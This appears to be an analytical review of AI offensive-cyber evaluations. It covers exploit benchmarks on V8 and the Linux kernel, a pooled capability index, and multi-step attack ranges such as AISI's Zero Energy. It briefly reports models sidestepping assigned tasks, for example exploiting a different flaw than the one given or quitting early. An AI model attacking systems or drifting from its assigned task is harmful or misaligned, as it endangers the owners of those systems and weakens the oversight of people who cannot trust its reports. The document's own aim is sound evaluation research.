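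If this is right, the transfer is on a much larger scale than in any of the experiments with small models. Mythos Preview often produced a working exploit without help, while Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier, almost never did. Cheng and colleagues add that the improvement appears in all three of ExploitGym's target groups (ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel). A general cause would explain this better than practice on one kind of target, although training on all three could produce the same pattern.

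A model can also learn a skill that nobody explicitly trained it to have. The public web has many security tutorials, bug reports and published exploits, and training in programming presumably includes a lot of practice at finding and fixing errors. Wei and colleagues left paraphrase tasks out of training when they tested natural language inference because the two were too similar. By that standard, a developer who wanted to hold out hacking would also have to leave out much of debugging, which a company that sells coding models is unlikely to do.

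The flaws Mythos Preview found were previously unknown, so it could not have memorized them, but they can still belong to a very familiar type. Carlini and colleagues mostly describe memory errors, which they chose partly because a computer can easily confirm them and partly because the researchers knew this type well. These discoveries are therefore good evidence that the model's skill generalizes to new flaws, but much weaker evidence about new classes of flaw.

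### Models that Anthropic tried not to train for hacking

Some of Anthropic's later models come closer to having a real held-out class. The company tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training, according to a statement quoted by ITPro. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi summarizes the results as ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar in cybersecurity. This suggests that a model can become more capable without getting better at hacking. But Anthropic may have done more than leave out hacking tasks, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer did only that.

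According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic "intentionally avoided" training its next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cyber tasks. Comparing the two is therefore a rough test of transfer, because any improvement in hacking should come from something other than deliberate training. The table also includes Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers stronger in cybersecurity than either.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
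|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: share of targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts that gave a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: average solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model gets access to one part of an open-source program and has to find and exploit a flaw without any clues about where it is. The test covers about 830 of these parts in 228 projects. In the Firefox test, the model gets examples of known crashes and has to turn one into a working exploit.

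Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on all of these tests. Anthropic concludes that the model's hacking skills probably come from general improvements. AISI's results, reproduced in the system card, are consistent with this. An early version of Opus 5 completed an entire attack on a simulated corporate network in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. A policy of avoiding cyber tasks didn't keep the model from becoming a capable attacker.

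Newer training data may have helped Opus 5. By May 2026, when its training data ended, Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws and Anthropic had written publicly about exploiting them. The flaws in ExploitBench were also public. Opus 5 could have learnt about these targets from web pages even if nobody at Anthropic set out to train it on them. This is less of a concern for OSS-Fuzz, where the model has to find a flaw in fully patched software. Opus 5 found flaws in about twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 4.8 did.

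Model size may explain why these results differ so much from Zhuo and colleagues' view that training in programming transfers poorly. They worked with models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues had earlier found that the same training could help large models with new kinds of task while making small ones worse. The models of 2026 are also much better at programming. If an exploit needs several difficult steps to work together, a moderate improvement in programming would make little difference until the model could complete all of them.

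The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but produced fewer than a third as many complete exploits. One possible explanation is that finding flaws is close to ordinary debugging and improves with it, while writing exploits takes more specialised practice. If so, the two should count as separate problem classes, because general training would carry over much more to finding flaws than to writing exploits.

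Model size may also help explain why Opus 5 fell short. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi thinks the lack of training on cyber tasks is part of the reason, but suspects that size matters too, since a bigger model may have its greatest advantage on the most complex tasks. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview also makes it hard to blame the lack of training alone. If that model learnt to write exploits without explicit training, Opus 5 should have been able to as well, unless it was too small or its other training was less suitable. Comparing two models of the same size, only one of them trained on cyber tasks, would help settle the question.

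A tester's conclusion about Opus 5 depends heavily on which skill the test measures. A test that counts only the flaws a model finds overstates what an attacker could do with Opus 5 alone, because it makes Opus 5 look about as dangerous as Mythos 5. A tester who relies instead on Opus 4.8's two exploits and Anthropic's policy of avoiding cyber tasks would judge Opus 5 to be far safer than it is.

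## Exploit benchmarks by kind of bug and target

If exploiting a flaw is partly a separate skill from finding one, it needs its own tests. Two benchmarks from May 2026 focus on exploitation, and their results can be broken down by class. ExploitBench covers several types of flaw in one browser engine, and ExploitGym covers three kinds of target. Both give the model a known flaw, so they don't measure how well it finds new ones.

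### From faulty code to full control

ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw in a version of V8 that people are using. Lee and Brumley divide exploiting a flaw into 16 steps, grouped into five stages.

A model first has to make the V8 engine run the faulty code. It then has to trigger the flaw, so that the faulty version behaves differently from the repaired one. Next, it has to gain some control over memory inside the V8 sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from such flaws, and then get past the sandbox to the rest of the program's memory. Finally, it has to take over the program and make it run the attacker's own code. Cheng and colleagues compare this to taking control of an entire browser tab, which is serious but doesn't give control of the whole computer.

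A grading program tests each submission in three rounds, changing the secret values and memory layout each time, and gives credit for a step only if it works in all three. A model therefore gets no credit for pasting in a memory address from a published exploit. Each of the nine models had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt and V8's normal defences switched on. The table counts a stage as reached if the model completed at least one step of that stage in any attempt. The last column counts only complete exploits.

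| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
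| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between models depends heavily on which stage a test measures. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 at triggering the flaw, where many earlier benchmarks stopped, and by 18 to 0 at the last stage. A test that counted only complete exploits would hide the difference between GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5, because it would give them the same score.

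### Types of flaw within V8

The public models' progress depended heavily on the type of flaw. They did best with type confusion, where a program treats one kind of data as another, in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. Several public models used these flaws to gain some control inside the sandbox, but none did so with flaws in the just-in-time (JIT) compiler, the part of V8 that translates JavaScript into fast machine code while a page is running.

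Lee and Brumley think the two types call for different reasoning. In the WebAssembly cases, few rules are relevant and most of the code is in one place. In the compiler cases, a model has to follow a program through several rounds of optimisation, and the flaw may appear only if the rounds happen in a certain order. But the grading probably exaggerates the gap at the triggering stage, because a faulty compiler can produce wrong code without causing a crash, and ExploitBench's checks for a triggered flaw miss this.

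Of Mythos Preview's 18 complete exploits, six are for WebAssembly type confusion, three are for what Lee and Brumley call the compiler family, and nine are for an older group of flaws. Lee and Brumley conclude that once a model has the general skill, the type of flaw predicts much less about whether it will succeed. If they are right, a tester could learn a lot about how a model would do on one type of flaw from its results on another.

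The evidence for this is thin. Lee and Brumley define the older group by age, so its nine successes are evidence about bug type only if we know what types they were. The compiler family is also rather loosely defined. Its three successes are labeled Maglev, Ignition and explicit resource management. Maglev is a JIT compiler, but Ignition is V8's interpreter, and explicit resource management is a JavaScript language feature. Under a strict definition, perhaps only one of the three is a compiler flaw.

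Lee and Brumley's chart of progress by type counts runs rather than flaws, but the run counts give a minimum number of flaws of each type that Mythos Preview attempted. Nine models with three attempts each make at most 27 runs per flaw. The 359 WebAssembly runs must therefore come from at least 14 flaws, because 13 would allow only 351. The minimums for all the types add up to 39 of the 41 flaws, and the remaining two could be of any type.

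| Group in the chart | Runs | Number of flaws | Complete exploits by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly | 359 | 14 to 16 | 6 |
| JIT compiler | 226 | 9 to 11 | 3 |
| JavaScript | 102 | 4 to 6 | 0 |
| Other | 321 | 12 to 14 | 9, if this is the older group |

The last column depends on a guess that "other" and the older group are the same flaws. If so, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 40% of the WebAssembly flaws, 30% of the compiler flaws, none of the JavaScript flaws and 70% of the rest. Its success would then still depend quite a lot on a flaw's group. If the older flaws are spread across all four groups, these rates are wrong.

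Even if the guess is correct, the samples are too small to show that type has little effect. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 16% to 68% for WebAssembly flaws (six successes on 15) and 7% to 65% for compiler flaws (three on ten). The model could be equally good at both, or several times better at one.

Older flaws may have been easier because people have had longer to publish explanations and exploits. Lee and Brumley saw models recalling general techniques rather than copying a known exploit, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation in one case, where Mythos Preview carried out a plan of attack that Lee and the researcher who wrote the original exploit had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex.

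A high success rate can also make differences between types hard to detect. Mythos Preview gained some control inside the sandbox on 35 of the 41 flaws, which leaves only six failures to compare across types. The public models failed much more often, so a difference between types was easier to detect. The conclusion about models with the general skill is also based on only one such model.

Many of the fixes that ExploitBench supplies include a test that triggers the bug. Some kinds of bug may be much harder to understand than others, and this help removes part of that difficulty. Lee and Brumley's conclusion may therefore hold for bugs that have already been found and fixed but not for new ones.

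### With and without coaching

Lee and Brumley ran every model with and without automatic coaching, which contained no hints about the flaw. The coaching told a model to submit something after 50 turns without a submission, to focus on the best result within reach once it had used three quarters of its turns, and to keep going if it stopped early.

These reminders raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached the middle stage, control inside the sandbox, from 13 to 22. They lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8, which put it behind GPT-5.5. Part of Gemini's drop was technical, because connection failures that ended an attempt early became about three times as common.

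Coaching helped less with the hardest stages. GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on two flaws without coaching and on one with it. Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on more flaws with coaching (27 instead of 21) but completed fewer exploits (16 instead of 18). Cheng and colleagues report that its two sets of runs together produced complete exploits for 21 flaws, so it exploited 13 flaws in both sets, five only without coaching and three only with it. Some of this difference is probably luck, since Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of its three attempts on the flaws it exploited without coaching.

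GPT-5.5 also ran in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, where it completed one exploit at about $10 per attempt instead of $51. Cheng and colleagues, writing a week after Lee and Brumley's paper, report that another company's model completed two exploits on the benchmark's public scoreboard, also with a proprietary scaffold. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore sensitive to the setup, but the setup explains very little of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

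### Ordinary programs, a browser engine and an operating system

ExploitGym has far more flaws and a simpler result for each. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. It has one attempt of up to two hours to run unauthorised code and capture a flag. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences such as address randomisation. They then switched the defences on and retested each model only on the tasks it had solved.

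| Target | Flaws | Mythos Preview | With defences | GPT-5.5 | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 (21%) | 25 | 71 (14%) | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 (21%) | 17 | 27 (15%) | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6%) | 3 | 22 (11%) | 8 |
| All | 898 | 157 (17%) | 45 | 120 (13%) | 21 |

With no defences in place, Mythos Preview did equally well on ordinary programs and V8 but much worse on the kernel. GPT-5.5's results varied less across the three targets. Mythos Preview leads overall because ordinary programs and V8 make up almost four fifths of the benchmark. If more than about 56% of the flaws were in the kernel, and each model's success rate on each target stayed the same, GPT-5.5 would lead.

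The difference on the kernel could be due to chance. If the runs are independent, two equally capable models would differ by this much about 7% of the time. The contrast between targets is harder to explain by chance. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 145 to 98 outside the kernel but trails it by 12 to 22 on the kernel. If its advantage were the same everywhere, a contrast this large would appear less than 1% of the time.

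The two-hour limit may be part of the reason. GPT-5.5 made about 5.4 calls a minute and Mythos Preview about 2.8, so GPT-5.5 could do more before time ran out. Wang and colleagues describe kernel exploits as especially difficult, partly because other system activity makes memory hard to predict and a crash gives the attacker little information. A time limit would hurt a slow model's results most on tasks that need many attempts. When Mythos Preview had six hours instead of two, it was still completing new exploits near the end, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

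The conditions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview itself. Wang and colleagues say that the model had an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that all the models had the same prompts. The kernel result is good evidence that the overall ranking doesn't hold for every target under these conditions, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 knows more about kernels.

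Comparing rows is also risky, because the share of flaws that can be exploited may differ between targets. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every flaw, and some flaws may be impossible to exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues privately estimated the exploitable share at 60% to 70% with defences off. If 65% are exploitable, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of those. Some of the kernel flaws come from a competition in which people submitted working exploits, while others come from an automatic bug-finding system, which doesn't guarantee that a flaw can be exploited. Within V8, models did better on flaws that people had reported than on those an automatic tool had found.

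This problem doesn't affect a comparison of two models on the same target, but low scores also have other causes. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often labeled a flaw unexploitable early on and stopped. Opus 4.7 had seven successes, compared with 15 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Its zero on the kernel may be partly due to stopping early.

### What defences and the judge changed

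Turning on the defences eliminated most of the exploits, but the share varied by model and target. Mythos Preview kept 45% of its successes on V8 and only about a quarter of those on the other two targets, while GPT-5.5 kept 11% on V8 and 36% on the kernel. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 on V8 by 38 successes to 27 with defences off and by 17 to 3 with them on. Testing only with defences off would have missed most of the difference between the two models on V8.

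Those 17 exploits also provide a check on ExploitBench, which used the same engine with its defences on. Mythos Preview succeeded on 44% of the flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% of ExploitGym's V8 flaws. ExploitBench supplied the repair and allowed three attempts, and Epoch AI describes the benchmark's chosen flaws as known or strongly suspected to be exploitable. So a model's success rate can differ greatly even within a class as narrow as flaws in V8 with defences on, depending on which flaws the tester picks and what help the model gets.

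ExploitGym's judge, which accepts a flag only if the model used the flaw it was given, also had a large effect on the scores. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted, so judging widened the gap between the two models from 16 flags to 37.

Most of the rejected flags that Wang and colleagues inspected came from a model finding a more useful flaw near the one it was working on. Less often, the model treated the given flaw as unexploitable and searched the program for others.

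The judges seem reliable. Two security researchers labelled a sample of runs and settled on a clear answer for 58. A judge built on GPT-5.5 matched all 58 labels, and one built on Opus 4.6 matched 56. The Opus judge's only mistakes were to accept an exploit for the wrong flaw, in two of 28 cases. Anthropic's runs used only this judge. At the same error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, too few to change the overall ranking.

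### Later models on the same benchmarks

By September 2026, scores on both benchmarks had risen sharply. The figures for Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, and for GLM-5.2 come from a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). The others are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 30.4% |
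| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | – |

ExploitBench's standard score is the average share of the 16 steps that a model completes, not the share of flaws it fully exploits, Epoch AI explains. A model that ran and triggered the faulty code in all 41 cases, and did nothing else, would complete five steps each time and score 31%. Kimi K3 scored 32% without producing a complete exploit. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder, and completed exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to UK AISI / CAISI.

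ExploitGym scores are hard to compare over time because the test conditions change. In May, Wang and colleagues reported a score of 120 out of 898, or 13%, for GPT-5.5. A month later, OpenAI reported 25.95% for the same model, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. A specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 39.5%. OpenAI later tested Astra and Sol without the benchmark's six-hour limit, although it says this made little difference. Astra's 42.4% can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 17%, because the conditions changed as well as the model.

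If about 65% of the flaws are exploitable, Astra exploited roughly two thirds of the exploitable ones. The announcement gives one percentage for the whole benchmark, so it doesn't show whether Astra is as strong on the kernel as on ordinary programs. With a mix of targets like the original one, a model could score 42% by exploiting none of the kernel flaws and more than half of those in ordinary programs and V8.

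Astra's results on V8 show that scores can vary widely within a class. It scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on OpenAI's newer set of 20 V8 flaws. OpenAI built the newer set out of concern about memorization, which may explain some of the gap. But the newer test also requires exploits against official Chrome releases, and some of its flaws may not allow a complete exploit. The 39% is still a better guide than the 100% to how Astra would do on a new V8 flaw, though it could be too low.

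Lee and Brumley argued that the 300-turn limit wasn't what held the public models back, because failed attempts didn't cluster at 300 turns. On the newer flaws, OpenAI found that the same limit did hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 5.5% with it and 11.5% in runs that hit fewer limits. The limit may affect stronger models more because they can make use of the extra turns.

### One index for many skills

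Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, including both exploit benchmarks, several sets of CTF challenges and some simulated networks. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Pooling benchmarks into one index can place models on a single scale even if they were run on different tests. It also avoids relying on a benchmark that has become too easy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked similar partly because many of the tests people first used to compare them were close to saturation. The difference became clear when harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared.

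Indices of this kind usually rest on a simple model from educational testing, item response theory. In a common version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. If *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. The method fits *C*, *D* and *a* to all the known scores.

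Each model has only one *C*, so a model with a higher *C* should do better on every benchmark, whether it concerns web pages, browsers or kernels. If one model is better than another at browsers but worse at kernels, the formula treats the difference as noise. Epoch AI also enters ExploitGym as a single average, which removes the reversal on the kernel before the calculation begins.

ExploitGym partly supports the idea of one general ability, because the models rank similarly on all three targets. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are always the top two, GPT-5.4 is usually well behind them, and the other four solve few tasks of any kind. An index that separates these groups reflects a real difference, but it is least helpful for comparing the top two, whose order depends on the target.

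The two leaders also solved different sets of tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview failed, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's total. This is compatible with a general ability, because each model had one attempt per task and the formula allows for luck. But someone with access to both models could exploit more flaws than either model's score suggests. Wang and colleagues counted 239 tasks solved across all the models, including some six-hour runs, compared with 157 for the best single model in two hours.

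An index also depends on which tests it includes. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index measure exploitation, so Epoch AI looked separately at how well Mythos Preview finds flaws, and was less certain of the answer. In May 2026, after some companies had gained access to Mythos Preview, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. But spending on the search had also risen, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw. Someone who treats the index as a measure of general hacking ability might assume that the model had improved as much at finding flaws as at exploiting them.

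UK AISI / CAISI took a similar approach with Kimi K3, using a scale on which each 400 extra points means ten times the odds of solving a task. They estimated the other models' overall cyber scores from tasks in several areas, but they based Kimi K3's on ExploitBench alone because the way it was hosted limited the tests they could run. They therefore gave its score a wider confidence interval. Yet its skill with V8 exploits is a good guide to its other hacking skills only if models that are better at one tend to be better at the other. In the same assessment, the model that had completed none of the 41 exploits took over a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts.

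## Tests on whole networks and on systems with no planted flaw

Attacks on companies, such as the simulated one that Kimi K3 completed, often take dozens of steps across many machines, and a model can complete them without exploiting a browser engine. Testers measure how well a model does this on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The model has to plan the attack, carry out the steps in a workable order and recover when one fails.

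### Why single skills may not combine

A model that can do every step of an attack may still fail at the whole attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces the company's test of multi-stage attacks, describes a common pattern in which models do well on individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between possible next steps or fix their own errors. Short exercises rarely reveal this because they end before errors can build up.

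Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk", but this doesn't follow, because a test that misses a model's failures makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Irregular makes a better argument elsewhere in the same text. A model that can manage a whole attack could guide an unskilled person through one, and single-task tests don't measure that ability.

How much the number of steps matters depends on what happens when a step fails. Without retries, every extra step makes the whole attack less likely to succeed. But if a model can try each of 32 independent steps ten times, a 50% success rate per try is enough to complete the attack 97% of the time. Retries are much less risky on a simulated network than on a real one, where each failure might alert somebody.

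Irregular distinguishes tests of a single task, of one sequence of steps, and of a complete attack with several possible routes. *PACEbench* similarly has separate scenarios for single flaws, chains of flaws and defended targets. Comparing a model's results across these levels can help show whether it lacks a skill or can't combine the skills it has.

### Two networks with a planted route

AISI's first two ranges each contain a weak route that the institute left for models to find. "The Last Ones" simulates a small, poorly defended company network, and attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. In both, the model starts with access to the network.

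In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack, while Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. Progress on the industrial system was much slower. The most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

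Counting steps overstates the progress. The best run on the company network completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole task, or 43%. The ten remaining steps were therefore about three times as long, on average, as the completed ones. These times are rough, and AISI later put the total at 20 hours.

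Models got up to 59% better when AISI raised their budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker could get the same improvement by paying for more tokens, without any particular technical skill.

However, the relationship was logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. One such increase took Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to about 16, which means each further step required about 50% more total tokens. If that trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times AISI's largest budget to average all 32 steps, and a better model completed all 32 first.

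### High scores on single skills, mixed results on networks

That model was Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level CTF challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, finishing it in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18.

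The CTF score would have been a poor predictor of the network result. If the 73% success rate had carried over, the model would have taken over the network more than twice as often as it did. Treating the network as 32 expert challenges in a row gives a chance of about one in 24,000. That estimate is far too low, probably because many of the steps are easier than an expert CTF and the model can try again after a mistake.

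AISI then tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, and published the results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Took over The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six takeovers could easily be luck. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

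AISI's single-skill tasks left almost no room to measure further improvement in these models. Six of the tasks would take an expert at least eight hours, and the longest would take 12. With a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

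The Last Ones would take an expert 14 or 20 hours, depending on the estimate. That is at most two and a half times as long as the shortest of those six tasks, and AISI allowed up to 40 times as many tokens for it. Yet GPT-5.5 failed seven times out of ten. Length alone probably doesn't explain this, which suggests that combining skills adds difficulty. The comparison is rough, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its single-skill tasks and has few such timings for the longest six.

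AISI also uses the single-skill tasks to estimate a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both of the newer models then exceeded that trend. But AISI applies these estimates only to tasks similar to those in its test. It didn't calculate a time horizon for network attacks because it had only two ranges.

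### Where the industrial attack stopped

In its first tests, Mythos Preview could take over an office network but not Cooling Tower, an industrial system. AISI found that the model had got stuck in Cooling Tower's IT sections, which are ordinary computing rather than industrial equipment. AISI therefore warned that the result doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at industrial attacks, so it may not be a failure to generalize to a new class.

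The same problem affects any test whose steps must be done in order. A model that fails an early step isn't fairly tested on the later ones, even if it has the skills they require. To measure skill with industrial equipment separately, a tester could start some runs with the IT steps already complete.

Attackers could have one AI model build on the progress another has made against a target. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a case in which this saved time and money. A model that can do only the second half of an attack may therefore still be useful to an attacker, even though it would fail every complete run.

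The newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so it could handle both the industrial and the IT steps. This makes it less likely that industrial equipment stopped the earlier version, but doesn't rule it out, because the newer version was better at hacking in general. GPT-5.5 couldn't complete the whole attack under AISI's conditions, but its failure doesn't show that industrial systems were the reason.

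### Zero Energy

A planted route is one that a tester already thought a model might find, so AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range's defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automatic protection software.

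AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave it no other guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models did this in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The typical times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
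|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). However, the time it takes to build a network is weak evidence of how long a human attacker would need to break into it.

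The Astra models' methods are also evidence of skill beyond known puzzles. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A model that could only recognise familiar weaknesses and repeat published attacks would have had far fewer ways to make progress here.

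Reliability had improved quickly too. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reported that AI systems could complete some realistic attacks but struggled with long chains of steps, and that their results varied widely from one run to the next. In AISI's November test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its true success rate on this network above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

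### A head start and missing defences

Several features of the test made the task easier than AISI had intended. The most important was a configuration error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than they should have had. They had no login details, but in effect they began as an attacker with a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

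Real administrators make configuration errors too, so the mistake doesn't make the result meaningless. But The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also began after the attacker had gained access, so results from these three ranges don't cleanly measure how well a model breaks into a network from outside. Breaking in may be a different problem class from moving around inside a network.

AISI also ran the range without security updates from September 2026 or later, and without one of Windows' built-in protections, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. This could make an attack easier, because there is less to explore, or harder, because there are fewer weak points.

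The tests left out OpenAI's cyber safeguards too, so the results don't describe how the public versions would behave.

The models also had no internet access or human help, which may have held them back. AISI thinks that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results, and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol's failures are therefore weaker evidence than the Astra models' successes. According to Constantin, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

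### Single skills, scenarios and real products

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at three levels of difficulty: single skills, complete attacks and real products. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that the company's Atomic Challenges are small, private tasks that each test one skill and are built to avoid overlap with public challenges. CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attacks.

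Irregular's *FrontierCyber* introduces the third suite, whose targets are real phones, databases, hosted services and networks. Irregular plants no flaws in them and doesn't tell the model where to look. Some challenges require the model to discover a new flaw, while others can involve a known flaw in a realistic configuration.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
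| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% |

On single skills other than evasion, GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost as good as GPT-6 Astra. The difference becomes large only when a model has to complete a whole attack or find its own way into a real product. The gap was even wider on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded 11 out of 11 times. A tester who relied on the first two rows of the table would have missed most of the improvement.

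Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. It averaged 100% on two of the three skills, so the two challenges it never solved must both concern evasion, the third skill. The total of 20 out of 22 doesn't show that the failures all belong to one class.

On CyScenarioBench, Astra averaged 59% but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so an attacker who could make several attempts would have a success rate above 59%. These scenarios are also closer to real companies than Zero Energy in some ways, because Irregular includes simulated employees and monitoring tools that respond to what the attacker does. Irregular acknowledges, though, that a simulation can't fully reproduce human behaviour or a real company's defences.

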